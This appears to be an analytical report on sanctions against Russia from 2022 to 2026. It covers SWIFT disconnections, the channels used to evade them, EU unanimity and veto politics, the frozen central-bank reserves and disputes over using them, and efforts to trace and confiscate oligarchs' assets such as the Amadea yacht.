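The list has grown much faster since. EUbusiness' *EU adopts 20th package of sanctions against Russia* (2026) gives a total of 70 banks in spring 2026, and the European Commission's *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia* (2026) gives more than 100 in July. The additions for March and October 2025 below are the differences between successive published totals.

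| When | Russian banks added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 7 | 7 |
| June 2022 | 3 | 10 |
| March 2025 | 13 | 23 |
| July 2025 | 22 | 45 |
| October 2025 | 5 | 50 |
| April 2026 | 20 | 70 |
| July 2026 | 33 | 103 |

In July 2025 the EU also tightened the messaging ban into a full transaction ban, which forbids Europeans to do almost any business with a listed bank. EUbusiness reported that the new ban covered the 23 banks already listed as well as 22 new ones. European banks could no longer carry out payment orders that any of these banks sent by fax, apart from narrow exceptions such as humanitarian payments. That loophole had been open for more than three years for banks that were not under an asset freeze.

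Maksenko's *Russia without SWIFT*, an article based on Ukrainian intelligence, reports 93 disconnected institutions, which matches none of the EU's totals. An asset freeze does not by itself remove a bank from SWIFT, though people tend to confuse the two. On 16 November 2026 the EU froze the assets of nearly 50 more Russian banks and financial institutions, according to Xinhua's *EU adds 113 individuals, entities to Russia sanctions list* (2026). A week later the Commission proposed removing about 60 more from SWIFT, according to Xinhua's *European Commission proposes 22nd round of sanctions against Russia* (2026). If the member states agree, the total number disconnected will pass 160.

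### How payments continued

Disconnection hurt the banks on the list. Drott, Goldbach and Nitsch (2024), in *The Effects of Sanctions on Russian Banks in TARGET2 Transactions Data*, used records of individual bank accounts in the euro settlement system to compare the EU's sanctions of 2014 and 2022. Sanctioned Russian accounts became less likely to have any transactions, and the amounts fell where transactions continued. In a summary for Germany's central bank, Drott and Goldbach (2023), in *Lower TARGET2 payment flows due to EU sanctions against Russia*, report that exclusion from SWIFT had a greater effect than any other financial sanction. Fax and email were evidently poor replacements, which is evidence against the view that cutting off messaging is the weaker sanction, at least for payments in euros.

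But the study measured the damage to the listed banks, and Russia as a whole may have lost much less. The study did not investigate evasion and could not rule it out. When VTB's euro payments fell, some of its customers may have stopped trading with Europe, while others had probably just changed banks.

The easiest way around the disconnections was to switch to a bank that was still connected, and for the first three months even Sberbank was available. Each addition to the list since then has left fewer banks to choose from. The November 2026 freezes came more than four and a half years after the first disconnections. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) titled an announcement of them *The EU extends sanctions to nearly all major Russian banks* (2026), which suggests that few large banks remain untouched.

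Russia also had its own messaging system, SPFS, which its central bank had run since 2014. In 2022 it had around 400 users, compared with SWIFT's 11,000, and few of them were foreign. It was adequate for payments inside Russia but nearly useless for paying a supplier abroad unless the supplier's bank joined too. The EU has no authority over SPFS, so it has targeted the foreign banks that connect to it. In July 2025 it made such banks easier to sanction. In April 2026 it banned dealings with four banks in Kyrgyzstan, Laos and Azerbaijan for connecting to SPFS or otherwise undermining the sanctions, and in July it added another Kyrgyz bank with SPFS links.

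China's CIPS, which dates from 2015, is a bigger problem for the EU in principle, because China's central bank supervises it. Stamegna and Boehm judged in 2022 that it did not match SWIFT's reach. The EU's summaries of its 20th and 21st packages contain no measure against CIPS itself. Sanctioning a small Kyrgyz bank has very little effect on Europe, whereas banning dealings with China's main cross-border payment system would disrupt a great deal of Europe's trade.

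The newest substitute, A7A5, does not use bank messages at all. It is a stablecoin, a digital token meant to hold a fixed value against a currency, in this case the rouble. A Russian importer can buy the tokens with roubles and send them to a supplier or middleman abroad, who sells them on a crypto exchange for something more useful. No single company runs the shared ledger on which the transfer takes place, so governments have no equivalent of SWIFT to command. The EU has concentrated on the exchanges and issuers, which are easier to identify.

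American officials were already looking into sanctions on Russia's crypto market in the first days of the war, according to Mattingly. BeInCrypto's *EU’s 20th Sanctions Package Targets Entire Russian Crypto Sector Starting May 2026* reports that the EU did not ban the rouble token A7A5 until its 19th package, in October 2025, which also banned two affiliated Kyrgyz companies, Old Vector and Grinex. The 20th package then banned dealings with every Russian crypto provider and the use of a second rouble token, RUBx, and of the digital rouble that Russia's central bank is developing. In July 2026, according to EEAS's *21st package of sanctions*, the EU banned dealings with 14 more platforms, in places such as Georgia, Panama and the Emirates, and sanctioned four more targets tied to A7, a cross-border payment network that had spread to Africa. It also gave itself the power to ban dealings with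 any crypto provider in a country that lets its platforms help Russia, a measure similar to the secondary sanctions on foreign banks.

Maksenko lists some cruder methods: cash, accounts abroad, and netting, in which firms that owe each other money pay only the difference. She says that neither these methods nor crypto can fully replace SWIFT. Ukrainian intelligence has an interest in showing that sanctions work, but the claim is consistent with the fall in euro payments that Drott and colleagues measured. The EU's announcements give no volumes for any of these channels, so nobody can use them to calculate what share of the lost payments Russia has recovered. The EU was still strengthening enforcement in November 2026, when the Commission announced a task force on enforcing the crypto sanctions.

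## Why the allies agreed within days in February 2022 and took longer afterwards

The coalition took less than three days to agree on freezing Russia's reserves and disconnecting Russian banks from SWIFT, and it has rarely moved that fast since. The EU took more than three months after the invasion to ban Russian oil, and nearly five years on, its governments still can't agree on whether to use the frozen reserves for Ukraine. February 2022 is a useful benchmark only if the conditions that allowed such fast agreement could recur.

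There are four common explanations for the allies' speed. Officials had prepared for months, the invasion shocked governments into acting, a handful of people did most of the negotiating, and the sanctions cost the allies little because they spared energy. All four conditions held in February 2022, so we cannot tell from that episode alone which of them mattered. Slower cases help to separate them because each lacked at least one.

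| EU measure | Trigger | Adopted | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic sanctions on Russia, 2014 | Annexation of Crimea, 18 March | 31 July | 135 |
| Sanctions on Belarus, 2020 | Disputed election, 9 August | 2 October | 54 |
| Reserves freeze, 2022 | Invasion of Ukraine, 24 February | 28 February | 4 |
| Oil embargo, 2022 | Invasion of Ukraine, 24 February | 3 June | 99 |

### Months of preparation

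The months of pre-war calls between Washington and Europe were probably not the main reason for the speed, because the allies did not move fastest on the measures they had prepared most. Planners had worked harder on the SWIFT ban than on the reserves freeze, yet the allies agreed on both the same evening, and the freeze became law 12 days before the ban took effect.

The 2014 sanctions are a better test, because that year the EU had a plan for months without acting on it. Three days after Russia annexed Crimea, EU leaders asked the Commission to prepare economic sanctions. Until late July, they went no further than travel bans and asset freezes on listed people and organisations. On 17 July, a missile shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board, most of them Dutch. Two weeks later, the EU adopted restrictions on Russian banks, arms and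 oil technology. The drafts may have been rougher than those of 2022, but a lack of drafting time did not hold governments back from March to July.

Preparation helps explain how much the EU could do in the first days. On 23 February 2022, two days after President Putin recognised two breakaway regions of Ukraine as independent, the EU sanctioned 351 members of the Russian parliament and 27 other people (Fiott and Tercovich, 2023, *Qualified majority voting in EU foreign policy*, a study for the European Parliament). A list like that needs names and legal grounds, which officials can't easily assemble in two days. The EU also had the 2014 regulation to amend, so some of the preparation dated from the slower 2014 case.

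### The shock of the invasion

MH17 is the best evidence that a shock can end a stalemate. The 2022 decision on SWIFT followed a similar pattern. Fiott and Tercovich report that Germany, Austria, Italy, Hungary and Cyprus at first objected to disconnecting Russian banks because they feared that Russia would cut off their gas in return. The allies announced the measure within two days of the invasion. New planning could not have changed five governments' minds in that time, though it must have helped that the announcement covered only "selected" banks, which left room to spare those that handled gas payments.

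The 2020 crisis in Belarus was a weaker shock than the invasion of Ukraine. President Lukashenko claimed victory in an election that the EU considered neither free nor fair, and his police beat and jailed protesters. But no army had crossed a border, and few European voters felt threatened.

The EU's pace after February 2022 also fits the idea that urgency fades. By Fiott and Tercovich's timeline, the EU agreed on its next packages on 15 March, 8 April, 3 June, 21 July and 6 October, so the gaps grew from about two weeks to eleven. It had adopted another 13 by July 2026, or roughly one every three and a half months. The slowdown is weaker evidence of fading urgency than it looks, because governments had also used up the easy measures by then.

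Shock at Russia's actions could not remove some EU countries' dependence on Russian oil pipelines. In early April 2022, reporters and Ukrainian officials found the bodies of hundreds of civilians in Bucha, a town near Kyiv that Russian troops had occupied. The EU banned Russian coal within a week. It then spent most of May arguing about oil, which its landlocked members could not replace as easily.

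### Negotiation by a few people

A few people around von der Leyen in Brussels and Daleep Singh in Washington did much of the work on the sanctions. According to Portela (2022), in *Sanctions, Conflict and Democratic Backsliding*, the EU normally begins with travel bans and asset freezes on individuals, then embargoes arms and surveillance equipment, and only then restricts trade and finance. Sometimes it first passes a legal framework with an empty list of names, as a warning. In 2022 it went straight to financial restrictions, which Portela attributes to the G7 having agreed on the measures before the Council adopted them. She also finds that the EU moved much faster than it had over the Syrian war in 2011.

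Only three of the EU's 27 members belong to the G7, so the other 24 received a package whose outline the largest allies had already settled. The Commission also shortened the EU's procedure by taking the first three packages of 2022 directly to the member states' ambassadors, skipping the working party that normally reviews sanctions line by line (Johannes Schäffer, *EU Sanctions and the Mirage of Unanimity*, Verfassungsblog, 2025). It also introduced "confessionals", where its officials met ambassadors alone or in small groups to learn what each government could not accept before they circulated a full draft.

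One of Fiott and Tercovich's interviewees said the packages were "pulled through the institutional process with low internal consultation". Others thought that private talks with each government left fewer chances to trade concessions. The evidence for this is fairly thin. For the Russian case, the study relies mostly on analysts at German and Polish think tanks, along with one Commission official, and the Commission has an obvious interest in claiming that its methods worked.

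The oil embargo is a harder test of those methods. The Commission, still led by von der Leyen, drafted it, but Hungary held it up. Through private talks, drafters can learn which terms a government will reject and save the weeks that 27 delegations would spend on the text. But the talks do little to change the position of a government that understands the proposal and doesn't want it.

### Low costs for the allies

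The coalition's first sanctions did not cover Russian energy. Within the EU, Belgium, Bulgaria, France and Italy worked to keep other goods off the lists, including diamonds, steel, rubber components and anything to do with nuclear power. Fiott and Tercovich count these omissions among the reasons the governments could agree so quickly. One interviewee told them that the EU had deliberately spread its sanctions over several packages, partly to hold some pressure in reserve and partly to leave time to deal with each country's worries.

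The oil embargo took longer to agree because its costs fell directly and unevenly on member states. Germany and Hungary resisted an immediate ban. Slovakia and the Czech Republic wanted longer to adapt, Bulgaria wanted an exemption, and Greece, Malta and Cyprus worried about their shipping firms. The Commission proposed the embargo on 4 May. Preiss, writing in The Parliament Magazine, reports that Hungary held up the deal for 26 days and that the EU adopted it only after exempting Hungary and two other countries. The same package disconnected Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, from SWIFT, so the dispute about pipelines delayed that sanction too.

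Fiott and Tercovich's interviewees thought the timing of the EU's sanctions depended largely on how fast countries could adapt their energy systems. Spain and Lithuania had already built terminals for liquefied gas and could switch away from Russian pipelines fairly easily. Germany, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic needed longer.

Low cost can't be the whole explanation, though, because in September 2020 Cyprus blocked the EU's sanctions on Belarus, which would have cost it almost nothing. Cyprus did not object to the sanctions themselves. It was in a dispute with Turkey over gas drilling in the eastern Mediterranean and wanted the EU to sanction Turkey as well, so it withheld its vote to get attention. The other governments failed to persuade Cyprus on 21 September but succeeded on 2 October. Britain and Canada, which did not need the agreement of 27 governments, had sanctioned Lukashenko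 three days earlier.

Nobody tried the same thing in the last week of February 2022, probably because it would have been too embarrassing to hold up the reserves freeze to win a concession on some other matter while Russian tanks were driving towards Kyiv. Hungary felt freer later in the year, when it threatened to make its support for sanctions conditional on the release of EU funds that the Commission was withholding over the rule of law.

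Low costs and the shock of the invasion were probably the main reasons the allies agreed. Because costs were low, no government had a strong reason to refuse, and the shock discouraged governments from refusing for unrelated reasons. Preparation and the small negotiating group mattered more for how much the allies could enact once they had agreed. This conclusion rests on a handful of cases, most involving the same target and many of the same officials, so it could easily be wrong about how much each factor mattered.

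### Unanimity and the price of a veto

EU sanctions require every member state's consent, which looks like a recipe for delay. Fiott and Tercovich set out to measure the harm. They conducted 20 interviews and a specialist workshop, and studied four cases:

- In 2021 a single member state blocked an EU statement criticising China over Hong Kong. The EU's existing controls on sales of security equipment to Hong Kong stayed in place.
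- Cyprus delayed the sanctions on Belarus in 2020.
- In 2008 the EU sent a police and justice mission to Kosovo, although five of its members did not recognise Kosovo as a state. Cyprus used a "constructive abstention", which lets a government stay out of a decision without stopping it.
- Between February and October 2022 the EU adopted eight packages of sanctions on Russia.

They judged each case on speed, effectiveness, unity and openness to foreign influence, and then asked how a majority vote would have changed it. They concluded that unanimity doesn't necessarily slow the EU down, and didn't over Russia, but that it causes delays once a government threatens or uses a veto. They also think unanimous sanctions work better, because every government has committed itself to applying them.

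The finding about speed is close to a truism, since a unanimity rule causes no delay when everyone agrees. The study is also too generous to unanimity in the case of Russia. The eight packages include the oil embargo, which one government held up, so it's odd to say that unanimity "ensured speed of action". The study does establish that the effect of a veto varies a great deal. The delay was 11 days over Belarus and 26 over oil, while the statement on Hong Kong never appeared.

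In the Verfassungsblog article, Schäffer argues that the EU could weaken the veto without changing its treaties. EU sanctions rest on two legal acts, a decision and a regulation. The treaties require unanimity only for the decision, which sets the EU's approach to a country or a subject. The Council can adopt the regulation by qualified majority, which means at least 55 per cent of member states with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. In practice the Council writes all the details into the decision and copies them into the regulation, so each government can veto any detail.

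Schäffer would limit the decision to essentials, such as the aims, the sectors to target and the criteria for listing people, and leave the rest to the majority vote. The EU did something like this in 1998, when it followed brief policy texts on Yugoslavia with much more detailed regulations. The EU's top court has held that a detailed decision is lawful, so the Council doesn't have to change its practice, but Schäffer sees no treaty rule that would prevent it from doing so.

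If the governments had voted on oil by qualified majority, the supporters could have won, because the eight countries that Schäffer names as having objections held about 29 per cent of the EU's population, too little to block the decision. It is hard to imagine the other governments outvoting Germany on its energy supply, but they could have outvoted Hungary.

The short decision still needs unanimity, so a government that expects to lose the later vote can refuse to sign until the decision contains the exemption it wants. According to Leonard Schuette, a researcher on EU foreign policy whom Preiss interviewed, an outvoted government that usually follows EU rules might accept defeat on a minor matter, but one that often defies them, or has a core interest at stake, might not carry out the sanctions. Since the EU leaves enforcement mainly to its members, a ban could then pass sooner but go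 unenforced in a country that opposed it.

The proposal would have made no difference to the reserves freeze, because nobody tried to veto the freeze. It is more relevant to the period afterwards, when governments repeatedly had to decide whether to keep the freeze.

### Keeping the reserves frozen

The EU's economic sanctions on Russia expire every six months unless all the member states renew them, and for almost four years the freeze on Russia's reserves did too. A single government could therefore have blocked the freeze in February 2022, or ended it later by refusing to renew. Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister at the time, repeatedly used the renewals to bargain, though he always gave way before the deadline.

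On 12 December 2025 the EU removed this risk with a regulation that bans the return of the assets to Russia and has no fixed expiry date. The Council based it on Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows emergency measures when the EU's economies face serious difficulties. It argued that returning such a large sum would help Russia continue a war that was already damaging those economies. Article 122 requires only a qualified majority, so the regulation passed even though Hungary and Slovakia voted against it.

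The EU thus got around its own unanimity rule by treating a sanction as an economic emergency. The Commission took a similar route to phase out Russian gas, using the EU's powers over trade and energy. Critics can fairly object that freezing a foreign state's money is foreign policy, whatever its legal basis. Russia's central bank has challenged the freeze in court in Luxembourg, according to a March 2026 report by The Insider, linked in its *EU renews work on plan to use frozen €200 billion* (2026).

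### The argument over using the money

The EU holds about €200 billion of the frozen reserves, most of it at Euroclear in Belgium. President Zelensky said in November 2026 that Ukraine would need €115 billion in outside support in 2027. The frozen money could cover that with about €85 billion left over, which makes it tempting to use.

The EU began with the interest on the frozen Russian assets, which it considered legally safer to use than the assets themselves. Even so, governments agreed to spend it on arms for Ukraine only in May 2024, and only "in principle", more than two years after they had frozen the assets in four days. In May 2026 Euroclear transferred €6.6 billion of this interest, according to The Insider.

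In late 2025, the Commission proposed using the rest for a loan. The EU would borrow the cash that had built up at Euroclear as Russia's bonds matured and lend it to Ukraine, which would have to repay it only if Russia paid reparations. Russia would keep its legal claim on Euroclear for the full amount, so the EU could maintain that it had confiscated nothing.

Belgium's government saw that, under the plan, Euroclear would owe Russia money that Ukraine had already spent if a court ruled for Russia or the sanctions ended. Euroclear couldn't easily raise that much, so the claim might fall on the Belgian state. Belgium therefore wanted the other governments to share the risk, and it complained that they showed too little solidarity. It could also lose the corporate tax it collects on Euroclear's earnings from the assets if the plan succeeded, though it spends this revenue on Ukraine, according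 to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms frozen Russian assets still on the agenda* (2026).

At a summit on 18 December 2025, Belgium persuaded the other governments to borrow €90 billion on the markets instead, enough to cover about two-thirds of Ukraine's expected needs for 2026 and 2027. The Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia did not block the loan, on condition that they would not have to pay for it.

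The argument over using frozen Russian assets started again in August 2026. On 24 August an unnamed senior EU official told reporters that member states did not want to reopen the subject and that the previous year's obstacles were unchanged, according to The Brussels Times. Three days later Sweden, the Netherlands, Spain and Poland asked for it to be reopened. Meduza's *Four EU countries push Brussels to reopen the frozen Russian assets debate* (2026) attributes their request to fears of another gap in Ukraine's finances. In their letter, which The Insider quotes, the four countries argued that using the assets would make Russia pay for the damage without delay and ease the burden on their own taxpayers.

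Belgium objected within a week, according to Euronews' *Belgium pushes back against new attempt to use Russian assets* (2026). Its officials insisted on a "legally watertight" solution that would protect Euroclear and the Belgian state. Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer, a former German defence minister, and Nathalie Loiseau, a French member of the European Parliament, suggested moving the assets from Euroclear to a new EU body. That would address Belgium's main complaint by shifting the risk to the EU as a whole. The other governments would then have to openly accept a risk they had been reluctant to share in 2025.

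The Commission gave mixed signals. By 11 September it had resumed work on options for Russia's frozen assets, with Germany leading the countries in favour, according to press reports summarised by The Insider. On the same day, *Russian assets not the focus now, Brussels says as calls grow louder* (Euronews, 2026) reported the Commission's public position that the assets were not its focus at the moment. By November the idea had stalled again. *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table* (Shandra, 2026) reports that Katarína Mathernová, the EU's ambassador to Ukraine, told a conference in Kyiv that bringing the assets into the talks on the EU's next long-term budget "would make the discussion impossible".

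That day the Commission proposed another ordinary loan, of €45 billion for 2027, and this failed as well, at least for the moment. The Irish Times' *Von der Leyen confident all EU members will back €45bn loan* (2026) reported that Slovakia, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Bulgaria did not intend to take part. At a summit that ended on 27 November, 24 of the 27 governments supported the loan. Eyal (2026), in *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall*, explains why that was not enough. A majority could approve the loan, but the budget guarantee behind it needed unanimity, and the Czech, Hungarian and Slovak governments each had a different reason to refuse:

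- Robert Fico, Slovakia's prime minister, argued that the loan was really a gift, because Russia would never pay the reparations that repayment depends on.
- Andrej Babiš, the Czech prime minister, wanted to recover €3.2 billion that he said his country would lose under the next EU budget.
- Péter Magyar, who had replaced Orbán, was much friendlier to Ukraine but said that Hungary's finances were too weak.

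Eyal blames the immediate failure on Germany. Chancellor Friedrich Merz, whose voters were becoming less willing to pay for Ukraine, said he would approve the EU's seven-year budget only if all 27 countries joined the loan. Fico called this "blackmail". The previous year's loan had passed because governments that disliked it could stay out, and Merz wanted to remove that option. The leaders planned to try again on 17 and 18 December, according to ABC News' *A Ukraine loan is in limbo after EU budget talks stall* (2026). France's president, Emmanuel Macron, said he would be unable to negotiate the budget after the end of the year because of the presidential election in April.

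### Why freezing was easier than using

A freeze requires little of the governments that impose it. They order a few custodians to refuse Russia's instructions, it costs them no money at the outset, and they can reverse it by repealing a few paragraphs. For a loan backed by the frozen assets, the allies have to decide who will pay if Russia wins in court, and most of that risk falls on one country. An ordinary loan moves the risk to taxpayers, so the allies have to decide which country's taxpayers will bear it. Governments that sympathize with Ukraine can still disagree about how to divide these costs.

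The allies were also under less time pressure after the freeze. In February 2022 Russia could have moved its reserves as soon as markets opened on Monday, so every hour of argument increased the risk of acting too late. Once the money was frozen, Russia could not move it, and governments could put off deciding how to use it without losing any of it. They did meet a deadline in December 2025, when Ukraine was a few months from running out of money, but they did so by choosing the option whose cost they could calculate.

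Fatigue surely explains some of the slowness. By 2026 the war was in its fifth year, the United States had stopped supporting Ukraine financially, and governments less willing to pay had taken office in Prague and Bratislava. But fatigue doesn't explain why agreement on using the interest from the reserves took until May 2024, when much of the original coalition was still in power and Washington was pressing Europe to go further. And Magyar's refusal to join the loan doesn't look like hostility to Ukraine. The allies would probably have been slow to agree on what to do with the reserves even in 2022.

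### How far American and European policy still match

The United States and the EU are both still freezing Russia's reserves, but they agree much less on their other sanctions. Washington closed its task forces on oligarchs' assets and later, in the autumn of 2026, eased the pressure on Russian energy.

In September 2026 President Trump signed a law, named after Senator Lindsey Graham and supported by both parties, that provided for new sanctions on Russia and tariffs on the largest buyers of its oil. On 16 October, days before it was due to take effect, he waived nearly all of its substantive measures, according to Raufoglu in *Trump Waives Graham Act Sanctions On Russia Before They Take Effect*. Legge and Regan (2026), in *Trump waives Russia-related sanctions before they kick in*, report a backlash from members of both parties. Mueller (2026) writes in *US sanction waivers are Russian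 economic boon* that Trump had waived sanctions on Russian diesel only weeks earlier. The day before the Graham waiver, the US Treasury extended a waiver for the Russian oil company Lukoil until 2027, as Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *US extends sanctions waiver on Russia's Lukoil until 2027*.

The EU, meanwhile, was tightening its sanctions. Its November freeze on Russian banks came exactly a month after Trump's waiver, and its governments were soon negotiating a 22nd package.

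The voting rules help explain the difference. The American law let one person set its measures aside in a day. In the EU, loosening a sanction before it expires takes the same unanimous vote as tightening one, so a government that wants to ease the pressure has to wait for a renewal date. Since December 2025, governments have not had that opportunity with the reserves freeze, so although the EU is slower to start than the United States, it is now less likely to give up the freeze because one leader changed his mind.

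Trump granted the October waiver because he wanted Russian oil to bring prices down, according to CBS News' *Trump waives tariffs on largest buyers of Russian oil* (2026). The Biden administration had spared Russian energy in 2022 for much the same reason, but as part of a joint plan with the Europeans, who depended on that energy far more than the Americans did. By 2026 the EU was phasing out Russian gas by law, while the United States was making it easier for others to buy Russian oil.

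## The search for oligarchs' assets

Russia's central bank held its reserves in its own name, at a few large institutions that obeyed a single order. The coalition also wanted to freeze the assets of rich Russians close to the Kremlin, which were harder to find. An oligarch's yacht may belong on paper to a company in the British Virgin Islands, which belongs to a second company, which belongs to a trust that names his sister as its beneficiary. Before anyone can freeze the yacht, investigators have to locate it and identify its beneficial owner, meaning the person who really controls or profits from it.

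Italy seized yachts and villas worth €143 million over one weekend in early March 2022 (Fortune, 2022). These were mostly famous properties with well-known owners. It took much longer to prove who owned the less obvious ones, and longer still to turn a freeze into a confiscation.

### The task forces and their powers

In March 2022 the coalition's largest members set up the Russian Elites, Proxies, and Oligarchs (REPO) Task Force. Ministers from its nine members (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Commission) signed the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Elites, Proxies, and Oligarchs Task Force Ministerial Joint Statement*, promising to use "all available legal steps" against the assets of sanctioned Russians. REPO was a forum for coordination that met six times in its first year. Each member still had to freeze or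 seize property under its own laws.

The US Justice Department's KleptoCapture was a team of prosecutors, so it could ask American judges for warrants and sue for ownership of what it seized. It needed help from local police to seize assets abroad. Its first seizure was the Tango, a yacht that the United States linked to the billionaire Viktor Vekselberg. On 4 April 2022, 39 days after the invasion, Spain's Civil Guard and American agents boarded it in Palma de Mallorca on a warrant from a judge in Washington, according to Fortune's *The U.S. just seized a $120 million yacht owned by oligarch* (2022).

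The European Commission created the EU's Freeze and Seize Task Force for the narrower job of looking for links between sanctioned people's assets and criminal activity, because a government usually needs evidence of a crime before it can confiscate property. The member states themselves froze the assets.

REPO also drew on financial intelligence units, the government offices that collect banks' reports of suspicious transactions. On 16 March 2022 ten of them agreed to exchange information on Russian money (*FinCEN, Allied FIUs Target Russian Finances*, 2022). The FIU Working Group (2022) included the Netherlands and New Zealand, which were not members of REPO in their own right.

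Suppose a French bank notices that an obscure company is paying the crew of a yacht, and reports it. The French unit can see that the money came from London but not who controls the account there. The British unit can ask the bank in London, and may find that the account belongs to a listed man's business manager, which would connect the yacht to the listed man in a way neither unit could have done alone.

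REPO's members also searched registers of bank accounts and beneficial owners where these existed, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Russian Elites, Proxies, and Oligarchs Task Force Joint Statement* (2022). But a register may only repeat what a company has declared. A Cayman Islands company bought the yacht Amadea in 2021, and its incorporation papers named a yacht manager, Evgeniy Kochman, as the company's sole beneficial owner. An American judge later found that the family of a sanctioned billionaire had been using the yacht as its own.

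### Why $58 billion is not a measure of completeness

REPO said in June 2022 that its members had frozen more than $30 billion of sanctioned Russians' assets in 100 days. By March 2023 the total had passed $58 billion, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Joint Statement from the REPO Task Force* (2023). Neither total includes the central bank's assets, which REPO listed separately.

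The share of Russia's reserves caught by the freeze can be calculated because Russia had published their size. Sanctioned Russians did not publish what they owned, and REPO's totals leave out the assets they hid best. The totals also grow when governments sanction more people, even if investigators get no better at finding assets. By March 2026 the EU's list alone had about 2,600 people and organisations on it, according to eucrim's *EU Reactions to Russian War against Ukraine* (2026).

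Governments also differ in what they count. In the second half of 2022 the EU reported freezing about €17 billion from 90 people in only seven of the 27 member states, according to Trends MENA's *EU froze Russian assets worth US$17bn since Ukraine war began*. An internal Commission document from late that year put the total at €68 billion, according to Ukrinform's *EU freezes EUR 68B in Russian assets*. Belgium accounted for €50 billion of that. Euroclear is in Belgium, so the larger figure probably included Russian securities held there that did not belong to listed oligarchs.

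The best-known estimate of Russian wealth abroad comes from the economists Filip Novokmet, Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman. In 2017 they noted that Russia had run large trade surpluses for decades but had few recorded foreign assets, and they inferred that much of the missing money was offshore. They estimated that rich Russians' offshore wealth in 2015 was about 75 per cent of Russia's national income, or between $800 billion and $1 trillion. REPO's $58 billion would be 6 or 7 per cent of that.

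That percentage understates the coalition's success, since most rich Russians were never sanctioned and some of their money was in places like Dubai, where the coalition had no authority. A fair test would compare the frozen assets with everything that sanctioned people owned inside coalition countries. Nobody has a reliable figure for that total, so the true share could be a fifth or four-fifths.

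Much of an oligarch's fortune is in Russia. Suleiman Kerimov, whom the United States accuses of owning the Amadea, was worth about $14.4 billion in 2022, and his family held 46 per cent of Russia's biggest gold producer, according to Fortune (2022). The coalition could not reach the company's mines, although it could freeze his villas.

### Assets that moved in time

Yachts are the easiest of these assets to track. Fortune (2022) reported that by 10 March 2022 more than a dozen were heading for small countries such as Montenegro and the Maldives, three were anchored in Dubai, and three had stopped transmitting their locations. The Graceful, which many people believe is Vladimir Putin's, had left a repair yard in Hamburg for the Russian port of Kaliningrad two weeks before the invasion. Later in March, after Britain and the EU had sanctioned Roman Abramovich, two yachts linked to him, the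 Solaris and the Eclipse, reached Turkey.

Two owners each had one yacht within the coalition's reach and another outside it. Italy seized Alexei Mordashov's Lady M, worth $27 million, while his Nord, worth $500 million, was in the Seychelles. Italy also held Andrey Melnichenko's $578 million Sailing Yacht A in Trieste, but officials found another of his yachts, worth $300 million, in a creek in the United Arab Emirates, according to Fortune (2022). The two men lost the use of yachts worth $605 million and kept yachts worth $800 million. This is a tiny sample, but it suggests that seizure depended heavily on where a yacht was at the time.

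Yachts were not always safe in countries outside the coalition. Fiji seized the Amadea at Washington's request. Montenegro, which Fortune had described as beyond the reach of Western sanctions, has held the Luminosity since March 2022, when the EU sanctioned the man authorities link to it.

An owner can transfer a company even faster than he can move a yacht. Reuters reported in 2022 that Melnichenko had handed his coal and fertiliser companies to his wife the day before the EU sanctioned him. The EU didn't sanction her until June, so the transfer may have given the family almost three extra months.

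### Freezing, seizing and confiscating

Freezing, seizing and confiscating an asset are different actions, though news reports often use the words interchangeably. A freeze leaves ownership unchanged. A seizure puts the asset in the state's hands, usually under a warrant, while a court decides what should happen to it. Only confiscation, called forfeiture in American law, makes the state the owner and lets it keep the proceeds of a sale.

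A government can freeze an asset by putting its owner on a sanctions list. To confiscate it, the government generally has to prove a crime connected with the asset, and being an oligarch isn't a crime. A Commission spokesman later put the EU total at €24.1 billion and said these assets were subject to freezing "but not direct confiscation", according to Report's *Volume of frozen private Russian assets in EU exceeds €24B*.

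Keeping a frozen asset until it can be confiscated can be expensive. Reserves earn interest, but a yacht needs a crew, insurance and fuel or it quickly starts to decay. Forbes' *扣押俄寡头的游艇，如今美国纳税人却要为这笔烂账买单* (2026), the Chinese version of its yacht investigation, found that 11 governments had frozen or seized at least 20 yachts, then worth about $4.3 billion. It put the cost of keeping them at about $390 million over four years. That figure is partly an estimate, because Forbes could confirm only the more than $100 million spent on five of the yachts. Italy had spent the most, close to $100 million on four yachts.

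Sailing Yacht A was still in Trieste in November 2026, where the mayor complained that it was costing taxpayers millions (Nadeau, 2026, *Italian taxpayers are paying millions to keep Russian yachts afloat*).

### The Amadea in court

The United States had sanctioned the Russian oligarch Suleiman Kerimov in 2018, so the Amadea, a 106-metre yacht, became a target as soon as officials thought it was his. The case took more than four years to go from a warrant to a ruling on appeal.

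| Date | Step | Months since the warrant |
|---|---|---|
| 13 April 2022 | A US court issues a seizure warrant | 0 |
| 23 October 2023 | The government sues for forfeiture | 18 |
| 11 June 2024 | The judge refuses to allow an early sale | 26 |
| 18 March 2025 | The court orders forfeiture | 35 |
| 10 September 2025 | The US Marshals auction the yacht | 41 |
| 1 June 2026 | The appeal court upholds the forfeiture | 50 |

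The government alleged that Kerimov, or people acting for him, had spent more than $1 million maintaining and supplying the yacht and had sent the money through American financial institutions. Those payments would have violated the sanctions on him and made the yacht liable to forfeiture under American law. Prosecutors would have needed a different case if the money had not passed through American institutions.

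Another Russian, Eduard Khudainatov, then claimed the yacht. He had run the oil company Rosneft and was not under American sanctions. His British Virgin Islands company, Millemarin, held the legal title. *Findings of Fact and Conclusion of Law*, the ruling by the trial judge, Dale Ho, describes the yacht's sale and use before the war. In September 2021 Millemarin agreed to sell it for €225 million to Errigal, a Cayman Islands company that was less than a week old. Errigal paid in full by the end of October, but Millemarin kept the title. Kerimov's wife cruised the Mediterranean on the yacht that October, and his daughter took three trips on it by February 2022. Khudainatov's side described the daughter's trips as charters.

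Ho concluded that Khudainatov was a "straw owner", someone who holds title on another person's behalf. The Second Circuit's appeal decision, *United States v. The M/Y Amadea* (2026), explains that a straw owner has no standing to object when the state takes the property, because he loses nothing of his own. Nobody else had come forward, so the government won by default. The courts never had to decide whether Kerimov owned the yacht, although Ho wrote that the evidence pointed to Kerimov's family.

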